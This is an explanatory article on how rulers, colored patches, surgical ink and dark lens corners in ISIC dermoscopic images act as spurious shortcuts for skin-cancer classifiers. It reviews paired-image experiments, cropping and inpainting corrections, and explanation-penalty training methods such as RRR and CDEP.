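# Correcting ruler, patch and skin-marker artifacts in skin-lesion classifiers

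## Skin-lesion images, the ISIC archive and the artifacts in them

Dermatologists examine a suspicious mole through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifying lens held against the skin. A photograph taken through this lens, called a dermoscopic image, shows pigment patterns that the naked eye misses. Researchers have trained neural networks on tens of thousands of these images to distinguish skin cancer from harmless growths. Many researchers got their images from the same public source, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

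Many of the photographs contain artifacts, meaning anything in the picture other than the skin and the lesion. Examples include a ruler along the edge, a colored sticker beside the mole, a purple line from a surgeon's pen, and corners darkened by the rim of the lens. Some artifacts appear more often with one diagnosis than with another because of how clinics took and collected the pictures. Such a link is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the collection but has no medical basis. A network that relies on it can score well on pictures from the same collection but fail on a patient whose doctor works differently.

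### What the classifier decides

The simplest classifier gives each image one score and uses it to label the lesion malignant or benign. A doctor could use that label to decide whether to take a biopsy. Other classifiers choose among eight diagnoses. One is melanoma, a malignant tumor of pigment cells, which both doctors and networks most often confuse with the melanocytic nevus, an ordinary benign mole. The remaining six are basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma (two other skin cancers), actinic keratosis (sun damage that can turn into cancer), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. The network assigns each of the eight diagnoses a probability, with the probabilities summing to one, and selects the diagnosis with the highest.

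### What the archive contains

ISIC has released a fixed subset of its archive for a public challenge in most years since 2016, and researchers usually identify their data by the challenge year. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists 1,279 images for 2016 and 2,750 for 2017, with melanomas making up about a fifth of each set. The 2019 set, which most of the correction experiments use, has 25,331 training images, of which 18 percent show melanomas, 51 percent nevi, 13 percent basal cell carcinomas and 10 percent benign keratoses. The other four classes each make up 3.5 percent or less. The 2020 training set has 33,126 images, but only 584 show a melanoma.

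The 2019 set combines HAM10000, BCN20000 and the 2017 challenge set. ISIC traces HAM10000 mainly to the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Some of the Vienna images predate digital cameras, and the acknowledgments in *The HAM10000 dataset* (2018) thank a colleague for scanning the slides. BCN20000 comes from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. For the 2020 set, ISIC again names Barcelona and Vienna, along with Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) attributes most of the images to Australian institutions. The yearly sets overlap, and after removing duplicates, the *Global Atlas* kept only 18,946 images under the 2019 label. The 2024 set differs from the others because its 401,059 images are crops from whole-body photographs, taken without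 a dermatoscope.

The diagnostic labels are more reliable than the parts of the images around the lesions. In the 2020 set, a pathologist confirmed every malignant diagnosis from tissue, and benign diagnoses are based on tissue, follow-up over time or expert agreement.

### How artifacts get into the pictures, and then into the network

Most artifacts come from ordinary clinical practice. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, explain that clinicians place a ruler to record a lesion's size and outline areas of interest in red, blue, purple, green or black ink. Dark corners, or vignetting, appear because the lens is round and the picture is rectangular. Hair stays in the picture because shaving it off takes time. The contact gel and the lamp add bright reflections.

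It is harder to tell what the colored patches are. Most machine-learning papers call them band-aids, but a journal's summary of *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) refers to color calibration charts in some of the ISIC images, which provide reference colors for later correcting the camera's. The difference is immaterial for the network because both are large, saturated and easy to detect.

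Training favors features that are easy to detect. For each image, it computes a loss, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and it adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on where in the image the evidence lies. In the dataset used in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020), about half of the 19,372 benign images contain a patch, and none of the 2,282 malignant images do. A feature that responds to the patches' saturated color can therefore classify about 9,700 of the 21,654 images correctly without any information about the lesion. Learning the border and texture of a melanoma also lowers the loss, but more slowly.

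### How common each artifact is, and beside which diagnosis

Four groups have published artifact counts relevant to the correction experiments, each using a different method. Rieger and colleagues found patches with a program that split each image into segments and selected those whose color differed strongly from typical light skin. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) used artifact labels for ISIC 2019 from an earlier project. Wegley and colleagues inspected all of ISIC 2019 by eye for ink and dark corners, with three independent reviewers checking the ink, and used a segmentation network with manual correction for rulers and hair. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) pooled hand labels for 2,001 benign and 2,000 malignant images from the 2019 and 2020 sets.

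| Artifact | Images | How many | Accompanies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored patch | 21,654 (Rieger and colleagues) | about half of the benign, none of the malignant | benign lesions |
| Colored patch | ISIC 2019 (Rane and colleagues) | 184 (0.7%) | nevus only |
| Ruler | ISIC 2019 (Rane and colleagues) | 260 (1.0%) | melanoma |
| Ruler | ISIC 2019 (Wegley and colleagues) | 3,445 (13.6%) | no split by diagnosis |
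| Ruler | 4,001 by hand (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues) | 29.3% of malignant, 21.1% of benign | malignant lesions |
| Ink | ISIC 2019 (Wegley and colleagues) | 621 (2.5%) | no split by diagnosis |
| Dark corners | ISIC 2019 (Wegley and colleagues) | 9,187 (36.3%) | no split by diagnosis |
| Dark frame | 4,001 by hand (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues) | 26.1% of malignant, 5.2% of benign | malignant lesions |
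| Hair | 4,001 by hand (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues) | 43.4% of malignant, 47.9% of benign | almost neither |

A single collection probably explains why the two patch counts differ so much, even though both describe "ISIC images". ISIC lists a set called "Moles in children", dated February 2015, with 9,251 images of benign moles from young patients. That is 48 percent of the benign images in the data of Rieger and colleagues, close to the "approximately 50%" that they report for patches. ISIC 2019 draws on Vienna, Queensland, Barcelona and the 2017 challenge, and does not include the children's collection as a whole. Its 184 patches may have come from the 2017 set, which ISIC drew from the archive itself. The ISIC listing does not mention stickers, so this explanation is an inference from matching sizes, though a fairly strong one.

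If the inference is right, it affects every experiment on the larger set. The children's collection contains no cancers, which would explain why no malignant image has a patch. Patched images would also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the patient's age and perhaps the camera. A network that no longer responds to the patch could still recognize the collection from these other differences.

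Two counts of the images with rulers in ISIC 2019 differ widely, at 260 and 3,445. The smaller count is almost certainly incomplete. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) ranked the images without a ruler label by how strongly a network's internal activations indicated a ruler, and the highest-ranked images contained rulers that no one had labeled. Anyone who uses these labels to select images without rulers will therefore include some that have them.

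### The same artifact can point in opposite directions

Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in ISIC 2019, which is high for such a rare label. When 1 percent of images have a labeled ruler and 18 percent are melanomas, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.22, even if every labeled ruler lies beside a melanoma. A value of 0.18 means that roughly 85 percent of the labeled rulers lie beside melanomas. It is unknown whether the 3,000 or so unlabeled rulers follow the same pattern. Part of the correlation may come from how people found the labeled rulers, if they searched for odd behavior among melanoma images first.

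In the hand count of Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues rulers are also more common in malignant images, by a factor of 1.39. Yet their text cites earlier research that linked rulers to benign lesions, and the behavior of their own networks fits the earlier research better. When they pasted rulers into every test image, only about 2 percent of the predictions changed, but between 79 and 97 percent of those changes, depending on the network, went from malignant to benign. These networks had apparently learned the ruler as a mild sign of a harmless lesion. (A pasted ruler can also cover part of a tumor, which would push in the same direction.)

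Multiplying the odds of cancer before seeing an artifact by the ratio between the two rates gives the odds afterwards. If the chance of malignancy starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, a ruler, with a ratio of 1.39, raises it to 13 percent. A dark frame, at 5.01, raises it to 36 percent, and hair, at 0.91, lowers it to about 9 percent. A patch has a ratio of zero in the data of Rieger and colleagues, so it lowers the chance to zero.

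The fivefold difference in frames, however, may partly reflect differences between the clinics' lenses, and a network would exploit it either way. The 2020 set has only 584 melanomas, so at least 1,400 of the 2,000 malignant images in the hand count must come from the 2019 set, while the benign ones could come from either. Dark corners are common across ISIC 2019, where Wegley and colleagues counted them in 36 percent of images, although their definition includes soft shadows.

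Ink is the clearest case of an artifact whose association with malignancy reverses between datasets. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive Model Correction* that skin-marker ink in ISIC 2019 is associated with nevi and benign keratoses. Pahde and colleagues write in passing that skin markers appear beside malignant lesions in this dataset, but their own analysis found a group of benign keratosis images in which the network was using the ink, which agrees with Bareeva and colleagues. Elsewhere, ink is associated with cancer. *DISSECT* (2021), motivated by a classifier that had relied on surgical markings to identify melanoma, built synthetic skin images with more of these markings on the melanomas, to imitate real dermatology images. Researchers in Heidelberg, who photographed the same moles with and without ink, suspected a similar association in the training data of a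 marketed classifier.

The correlation between ink and cancer depends on why clinics mark lesions. Surgeons mark lesions they are about to remove, which raises the share of cancers among inked lesions. A clinic that marks moles to find them again the next year lowers that share. Because the sign of the correlation varies between image collections, a correction that subtracts "the effect of ink" has to learn that effect from the network's training data, and it may be wrong for another hospital.

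### Measuring what a classifier misses

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, which is close to the proportion in Rieger and colleagues' data. A classifier sorts the lesions as follows.

| | Called malignant | Called benign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malignant | 60 | 40 |
| 900 benign | 45 | 855 |

Accuracy, the share of all lesions classified correctly, is 915 of 1,000, or 91.5 percent. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, is 60 of 100, or 60 percent, so it misses 40 cancers despite its high accuracy. Specificity, the share of benign lesions that it classifies as benign, is 855 of 900, or 95 percent. A program that labeled every lesion benign would have 90 percent accuracy and zero sensitivity.

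Accuracy can also hide errors caused by artifacts. Suppose that 20 of the 100 malignant lesions had a patch beside them, and that the network classified all 20 as benign because it had learned to associate patches with benign lesions. If it would otherwise have caught 12 of them, sensitivity falls from 60 to 48 percent, but accuracy falls only from 91.5 to 90.3 percent, which few readers of a results table would notice.

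Papers in this field also often report precision and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which in the table is 60 of 105, or 57 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 2 × 0.571 × 0.60 / (0.571 + 0.60), or about 0.59. With eight diagnoses, researchers compute an F1 for each class and average the eight with equal weight to get the macro F1, so that nevi, which make up half of the 2019 set, don't dominate the result.

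The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cutoff between "malignant" and "benign". It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A patch inflates it in a way that is easy to calculate. Let half of the benign images have a patch, and let the network score all of those below every cancer. Then half of all comparisons come out right for free:

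AUC(all images) = ½ × 1 + ½ × AUC(images without patches)

A network that reaches an AUC of 0.86 on images without patches will reach 0.93 on the full set, so a single AUC on patched data is weak evidence of how well a network classifies the lesions themselves.

### Clean, poisoned and external test sets

The test set is usually a random sample of about a tenth of the same collection. The artifacts in it therefore tend to appear with the same diagnoses as in the training images, so a classifier that relies on them can still score well. Researchers have three main ways to avoid this problem.

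A clean test set contains only images without the artifact. It measures how well the network classifies lesions without the shortcut, and whether a correction has damaged that ability. To make a poisoned test set, researchers insert the artifact into the test images, usually all of them, and measure how much the predictions change. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) crops real patches from randomly chosen images and pastes them into others. Bareeva and colleagues blend in a reflection, using a heatmap to set how strongly each of its pixels replaces the one beneath it.

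Pahde and colleagues show how much the choice of test images matters. They inserted a black circle, like the view down a microscope, into 20 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained three common types of network on the result. On clean images the networks diagnosed 81 to 87 percent correctly, about as well as networks trained without the circle. With the circle in every test image, accuracy fell to between 25 and 28 percent, and the networks misclassified at least 85 percent of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma. Rane and colleagues trained networks on a similar circle but tested them less harshly. They compared each network's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivities over the classes, on test data with the same share of circles as the training set and on test data with none. When the circle was in 10 percent of the melanoma images, balanced accuracy was only 0.2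 percentage points higher on the test data with circles, so an ordinary test set would hardly have revealed the network's dependence on them. When it was in 90 percent, the difference was 7 points.

An external test set comes from a clinic or collection that supplied no training images. It is the closest of the three to what happens when a hospital installs the software, but the hardest to interpret, because the cameras, patients, mix of diagnoses and artifacts all change at once. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) used trap sets, which reverse the link between artifact and diagnosis from training to testing, and also an external set of 872 dermoscopic images from a teaching atlas. Teachers choose instructive cases, many of which are hard for doctors as well, so a lower score on the atlas need not mean that the network relied on rulers. Test sets can also overlap with the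 training data. HAM10000 is external to a network trained only on pictures from Barcelona, but not to one trained on ISIC 2019, which includes HAM10000.

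## Ink and rulers next to the same lesion: the Heidelberg experiments

Doctors have reasons for marking some moles and not others, so inked and uninked lesions in an archive differ in more than the ink. To avoid this problem, Winkler, Fink and colleagues at Heidelberg University took dermoscopic images of the same 107 nevi and 23 melanomas with and without gentian violet, the purple dye in surgical skin markers (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). They also cropped the inked pictures by hand to remove the ink. A neural network approved in Europe as a medical device, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, then scored all three sets.

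| Images | Melanomas flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Nevi wrongly flagged | Specificity (95% interval) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 95.7% (79–99.2) | 17 of 107 | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 100% (85.7–100) | 58 of 107 | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 100% (85.7–100) | 3 of 107 | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) | 0.993 |

Based on the percentages that Winkler and colleagues report, a clinic that biopsied every flagged lesion would perform 39 biopsies on the unmarked set and 81 on the inked set. The extra 42 biopsies would find one more melanoma.

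### What the paired pictures can and cannot establish

Each lesion is compared with itself, so the patient's age, the skin around the mole and the diagnosis are the same in both pictures and can't explain a change in the score. Apart from the ink, the pictures differ only by small changes in angle, pressure or light from retaking the photo.

A poster from the same department, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, shows roughly how much retaking a picture matters. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions, varying the zoom and rotation, and scored them with Moleanalyzer pro, made by the German company FotoFinder. The predicted class changed between pictures of the same lesion 7.5 percent of the time (95% interval 5.8 to 9.2). At that rate, about 8 of the 107 nevi would change class, some in each direction. In the ink experiment, at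 least 41 changed from benign to malignant, far more than retakes could explain.

The result for melanomas is much less certain. There were only 23, and the rise in sensitivity from 95.7 to 100 percent comes from a single lesion. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would still detect all 23 in about 9 percent of such samples (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09). The interval for the cropped pictures extends down to 85.7 percent, so the data are compatible with a classifier that misses one melanoma in seven, but they make a large loss of sensitivity from cropping unlikely.

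The AUC fell much less than the specificity did, from 0.969 without ink to 0.922 with it. Of the 2,461 possible pairs of one melanoma and one nevus (23 × 107), the network ranked about 76 in the wrong order without ink and about 192 with it. Most melanomas therefore still scored above most nevi when both had ink beside them. Much of the loss in specificity came from a general rise in the scores, which pushed many nevi over a fixed cutoff. A higher cutoff for inked pictures would have recovered some of that loss, but the software would first need to detect which pictures contain ink.

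### Why the ink raised the scores

Heatmaps linked the false alarms to the blue markings, which supports the view that the network responded to the ink itself, but they don't show why. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma training images. This is plausible because doctors might be more likely to outline a lesion that worries them, a risk that *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* also raises. But it is a conjecture, and in ISIC 2019 ink is associated with benign diagnoses.

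A network can also mistake an artifact for cancer even if the artifact never appeared in its training images. In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on images without dark corners, half of them melanomas. When tested on images with large dark corners, it classified 99 percent of the benign lesions as melanoma, probably because dark corners resemble the dark brown or black of many melanomas. Purple ink might cause similar errors, since some melanomas have blue or violet areas.

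The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If ink was more common beside melanomas in training, removing the inked images or balancing them across diagnoses should help. If the network responds to ink because ink resembles melanoma, removing those images could worsen the problem, and training would need more benign lesions with ink. Counting the inked training images by diagnosis, retraining without them and repeating the paired test could show which explanation holds.

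### Scale bars and dark corners

The group next tested rulers in the form of scale bars. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, again used 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, apparently the same lesions as before. They digitally added six scale bars from several manufacturers to each picture, one at a time. Including the original, this made seven versions of each picture, or 910 images in total, which they scored with Moleanalyzer pro. Because the rest of the picture stayed identical, the comparison was not affected by the differences that arise when a lesion is photographed again.

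Without a scale bar, sensitivity was 87.0 percent (95% interval 67.9 to 95.5), specificity 87.9 percent (80.3 to 92.8) and AUC 0.953 (0.914 to 0.992). Thirteen nevi were false alarms. Four of the six bars reduced specificity to between 0 and 43.9 percent, which meant at least 60 false alarms. With the worst bar, the network flagged all 107 nevi. Sensitivity did not change significantly and stayed between 87 and 95.7 percent, so the network still missed at least one melanoma with the worst bar.

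Two of the bars also reduced the AUC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing. Changing the cutoff cannot repair the second loss, because the scores no longer separate melanomas from nevi. The differences between bars also make it hard to generalize about the effect of a ruler, since two designs caused no significant loss of specificity and another made the classifier useless. The direction of the effect also depends on the network. Rulers that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues pasted into their test images mostly moved predictions toward benign.

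Dark corners did less harm to the same product. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium and large dark corners to pictures of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones reduced specificity from 96.5 to 87.9 percent, raising false alarms from 6 to 21, but also raised the number of cancers caught from 54 to 58 of 60. The AUC was 0.961 without the large corners and 0.962 with them. The scores rose but still separated malignant from benign lesions about as well, so a higher cutoff for pictures with large dark corners could in principle undo the harm.

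### Cropping as a correction

Cropping doesn't require access to the network's weights or training data, so a clinic can use it with a commercial product. A person or a segmentation program must locate the border of the lesion, and there must be some clean skin between the border and the ink.

In the ink experiment, the cropped pictures produced 3 false alarms, against 17 for the pictures that never had ink. That is fewer than expected if cropping only removed the ink. The crop also removed other things around the lesion and enlarged the lesion itself. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* that Moleanalyzer pro shrinks every picture to 299 by 299 pixels. A tighter crop therefore leaves more of those pixels for the lesion. The experiment had no cropped pictures of unmarked lesions, so it can't show how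 much of the gain came from removing ink. It is also unclear whether the gain would hold for other networks, since one trained on pictures with a wide margin of skin could do worse on tight crops.

Cropping can't help when the artifact lies on the lesion, as hair and gel bubbles often do, or when a doctor has drawn across the mole. It also fails when the lesion fills the frame, because any cut that removes the corners removes part of the tumor. Large lesions are also the most likely to have dark corners in the image, since the doctor can't zoom in far enough to exclude the rim of the lens. Pewton and colleagues point out that a rectangular crop can also cut into an off-center lesion. Cutting off a melanoma's border removes much of the evidence for the diagnosis.

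Some researchers discard difficult images instead. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* started with 668 images and kept 349. It excluded images with hair, ink, lesions that extended beyond the frame, and several other obstacles, such as ulcerated tumors. That may be acceptable in a study, but a clinic also has to diagnose patients whose images have these problems.

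### Filling in the dark corners

Inpainting removes dark corners without cropping the picture, by filling them with colors continued from their edges. Pewton and colleagues tested two inpainting algorithms, Navier-Stokes and Telea, on the network they had trained without dark corners. They compared this with drawing artificial dark corners on the training images of both classes, so that the corners carried no information about the diagnosis. One version had a hard black edge and the other a soft edge like that of a real lens. These are the results on 423 melanomas and 423 other lesions, all with large dark corners.

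| Correction | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Inpainting, Navier-Stokes | 81% | 43% | 0.67 |
| Inpainting, Telea | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Training with hard-edged corners | 96% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Training with soft-edged corners | 39% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Training with hard-edged corners, then Telea | 65% | 62% | 0.71 |

Pewton and colleagues recommend artificial corners over inpainting, mainly because specificity rose. That is hard to accept for large corners, where the network trained with soft-edged corners missed about 258 of the 423 melanomas, while the uncorrected one missed about 4. The uncorrected network was also useless because it flagged nearly everything, so the correction only replaced one failure with another. Inpainting had a higher AUC on large corners than either kind of artificial corner, and combining hard-edged corners with Telea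 inpainting gave the highest. The recommendation is better supported for medium-sized corners, where AUC was 0.70 after soft-edged training and 0.66 after Telea inpainting alone.

None of these AUCs is good, and dark corners are probably not the main reason. The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.88 on validation images without dark corners, but 0.65 on test images whose dark corners covered less than 1 percent of the picture. Corners that small are unlikely to explain such a drop, so the two sets of images must differ in ways that removing the corners could not correct, perhaps in the clinics they came from or in how hard the lesions were to diagnose.

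Pewton and colleagues report that in an earlier study from their group, removing dark corners shifted the networks' heatmaps strongly toward the lesion but left accuracy about the same. They also increased the contrast of real dark corners and found faint patterns radiating from the edge of the lens, which they attribute to light from the dermatoscope's lamps. Plain black artificial corners lack these patterns, so tests that use them may miss some of what a network can pick up from real ones.

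### Tests since 2025

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ink comparison on a marketed classifier. Vollmer and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer pro on 350 lesions, each photographed both through a dermatoscope and as an ordinary close-up. They cropped the close-ups beforehand to reduce skin markings and dark edges. Cropping had thus become part of the group's own image preparation, but it also means the results show little about how the product handles ink. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the images only by zooming, rotating and retaking them.

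The 2019 result may therefore no longer describe the product that clinics use. The Heidelberg papers put its training set at more than 120,000 images in 2019, more than 150,000 in 2021 and 129,487 in 2025. These figures don't show whether the network changed between the tests or in what order the versions appeared. Winkler and Holger Haenssle, the senior author of the ink study, have declared fees from FotoFinder. Such an interest would favor the product, so it probably doesn't explain results this unfavorable, but a replication by another group on the current version would be more informative than further tests from Heidelberg.

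The manufacturer, FotoFinder, acknowledges that artifacts can influence the score. Its *Moleanalyzer pro* page advertises a heatmap, available only in the online version, that helps users see whether they may have done so. If the heatmap highlights ink, a doctor can crop the picture and run it again.

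## Penalizing attention to colored patches

Heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction are usually made after training. Some researchers instead calculate this influence during training and penalize the network whenever a colored patch affects its prediction. This method leaves the images unchanged, but it needs a mask marking the patch's pixels in each patched image.

### Adding an explanation error to the loss

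Ordinary training lowers the prediction error, such as −log *p*. Rieger and colleagues add a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error is the distance between the network's attribution for a region and a target the researchers choose. A patch has no bearing on the diagnosis, so its target is zero. The number λ sets how much this error counts in training. At zero, training proceeds as usual, and at very high values the network may stop using the patch but diagnose less accurately. Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000 across their experiments.

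The attribution itself can be measured in several ways. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Andrew Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the input gradient, meaning how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. It squares the gradients inside the mask and adds them up:

explanation error (RRR) = Σ over patch pixels of (∂output/∂pixel)²

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss a large influence. Suppose part of a network computes min(1, 5*s*), where *s* is the color saturation of the patch on a scale from 0 to 1. At a saturation of 0.9, the output is at its maximum of 1, and it would still be 1 if the patch were slightly paler. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the penalty, even though the patch may determine the diagnosis.

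Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), the method of Rieger and colleagues, estimates the patch's whole contribution. It splits the network's output, before the conversion to probabilities, into two parts:

output = β + γ

Here β is the part due to the patch and γ is everything else. The algorithm starts with the patch pixels in β and the other pixels in γ, then carries both through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* keeps them separate, because *W*(β + γ) = *W*β + *W*γ, but other steps do not. For example, many networks set negative values to zero between layers. If the patch contributes 3 and the rest contributes −1, the sum of 2 passes through unchanged, but the patch alone would have given 3. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for dividing the 2 between β and γ, and β is an estimate that depends on that rule. The penalty is the absolute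 difference between the patch's score and its target.

### Why CDEP avoids second derivatives

Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In RRR, the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training needs second derivatives, which take extra computation and require storing gradients for every layer. CDEP computes β during the forward pass, along with the prediction, so it needs only first derivatives.

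The difference matters most when researchers start from a network trained on other images and adjust only its last layers. CDEP needs no gradients for the frozen early layers, whereas RRR needs them all the way back to the pixels. CDEP had no such advantage in a small network with no frozen layers. In a test on handwritten digits, Rieger and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds per pass through the training data for CDEP, 11.2 for RRR and 4.7 for ordinary training. CDEP also used the most memory.

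### The first test on skin lesions

The ISIC experiment used the 21,654 images described earlier, 2,282 of them malignant, with masks from the automatic color filter. Rieger and colleagues left out another 2,247 images whose diagnosis was uncertain. They started from VGG16, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained only its last, fully connected layers. To offset the shortage of cancers, they gave both classes equal weight in the loss. The scores are averages over three training runs.

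| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain, patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

RRR did much worse than no correction, but it was trained under unfavorable conditions. Memory limits forced a batch size of 16, larger learning rates made training break down, and Rieger and colleagues could not search widely for better settings. In the digit tests, RRR worked well when the misleading cue was a gray square in a corner, with 99.0 percent accuracy against 97.2 for CDEP. When the cue was the digit's color, RRR scored 0.2 percent and CDEP 31.0, with chance at 10. A skin patch is more like the gray square because it is separate from the lesion, so the poor ISIC result may be due more to the training settings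 than to the penalty.

### Dropping the patched images instead

The second row of the table shows the effect of dropping images with patches from the training set. This requires no masks and no new loss, only someone to identify those images. On patch-free test images, it raised the AUC by 0.01 and the F1 by 0.03. CDEP added another 0.01 and 0.02, so dropping the images gave about half of the total gain in AUC and 60 percent of the gain in F1.

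The remaining advantage of CDEP is uncertain. The standard deviations across runs were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1. With three runs per method, the standard error of a difference could be as high as 0.005 for AUC and 0.010 for F1, so the advantage on each metric may be only about two standard errors. Rounding to two decimals adds to the uncertainty. Still, a modest benefit from keeping the images is plausible, because dropping them discards about 9,700 benign lesions, or 45 percent of the data. The benefit would matter more in a smaller collection.

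The AUC on all images is again roughly the average of two AUCs, one against patch-free benign images and one against patched ones. Solving for the second gives about 0.99 for the plain network, 0.98 for the network trained without patched images and 0.99 for CDEP, each with a rounding error of up to 0.015. The network trained without patched images could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, yet it ranked almost every patched lesion below the cancers. These lesions must be easy to recognize as benign for other reasons, as one would expect if they came from the collection of children's moles.

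A high score on patched images therefore can't show whether a network still relies on the patch. Testing that requires images with the patch removed or inserted. Rieger and colleagues instead used heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a different attribution method from the one in their penalty. After CDEP, the patches had less importance in the heatmaps, wherever they lay in the image. The reduction seemed smaller for patches close to light skin in color, perhaps because the color filter detected them less reliably.

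### The rulers remained

The penalty discourages attention only to the artifact that the mask marks. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measuring tool in 13 percent of the malignant images and 5 percent of the benign ones. If these shares hold for the whole set, about 300 malignant and 970 benign images contain one, and a lesion shown with a ruler had a 23 percent chance of being malignant, compared with 10.5 percent overall. Heatmaps showed that both the plain network and the CDEP network had learned to use the rulers.

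Rieger and colleagues treat this as another reason to use CDEP, and a second mask for rulers might well have helped. But someone has to notice each artifact before it can be masked. Rulers are also harder to detect automatically than saturated stickers, because they can be thin, transparent or the same gray as the dark corners in many images.

### What AUC and F1 imply about missed cancers

Rieger and colleagues report neither sensitivity nor specificity, and the same F1 can result from a wide range of sensitivities. An F1 of 0.61 could come from a classifier with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 0.61 / (2 − 0.61), or 44 percent, or from one that catches every cancer with a precision of 44 percent. For the plain network's F1 of 0.56, sensitivity could be anywhere from 39 to 100 percent. The AUCs are compatible with both ends of these ranges.

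If the scores of malignant and patch-free benign lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 determines the distance between the curves. With about 4.2 patch-free benign images per cancer, two cutoffs would then give an F1 of 0.61. One would detect about 81 percent of the cancers and the other about 53 percent. The first is more likely because the equal class weights favor a cutoff midway between the curves.

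The same calculation for the plain network gives 84 or 46 percent. CDEP may therefore have raised the F1 by reducing false alarms while catching slightly fewer cancers, or it may have caught more cancers. The published scores are not enough to determine which. The malignant class may also include cancers other than melanoma, so even a sensitivity figure might not measure how many melanomas were caught.

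### The 2023 re-test

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same images and masks and reported accuracy for each of three groups. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers from scratch and set aside 15 percent of the images for testing.

Heo and colleagues also tried worst-case training. For each training image, they search for the change to the patch pixels that raises the loss most, then train the network to classify both the original and altered images correctly. This method needs no attribution, and they got their best result by combining it with RRR. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage classified correctly, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the two groups without patches. The last column is an estimate explained below.

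| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Cancer, plain network with a stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.9 (± 2.3) | 96.5 | 79.6 (± 6.6) | – |
| RRR | 67.1 (± 4.8) | 99.0 | 63.2 (± 11.3) | 70 |
| CDEP | 72.1 (± 5.4) | 98.9 | 62.2 (± 4.7) | 65 |
| Worst-case | 65.4 (± 5.4) | 99.0 | 71.7 (± 6.7) | 72 |
| Worst-case and RRR | 69.6 (± 2.8) | 98.8 | 70.4 (± 4.1) | 68 |

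All four corrections reduced sensitivity. The test set must have contained about 342 cancers and 1,450 benign lesions without a patch. With these counts, the plain network missed about 70 cancers and CDEP missed about 129, but CDEP reduced false alarms among unpatched lesions from about 640 to 405.

In the training data, no cancers have a patch but half of the benign lesions do, so the absence of a patch doubles the odds of cancer. A network that has learned this gives all unpatched lesions a higher score, including the cancers. The plain network probably caught some cancers only because this increase put them over the cutoff. A correction that removes the increase lowers the scores of all unpatched lesions, so false alarms and detected cancers should both decline. If the increase were the same for every unpatched lesion, removing it would not change their ranking, which may be why the patch-free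 AUC in the 2020 experiment rose by only 0.02.

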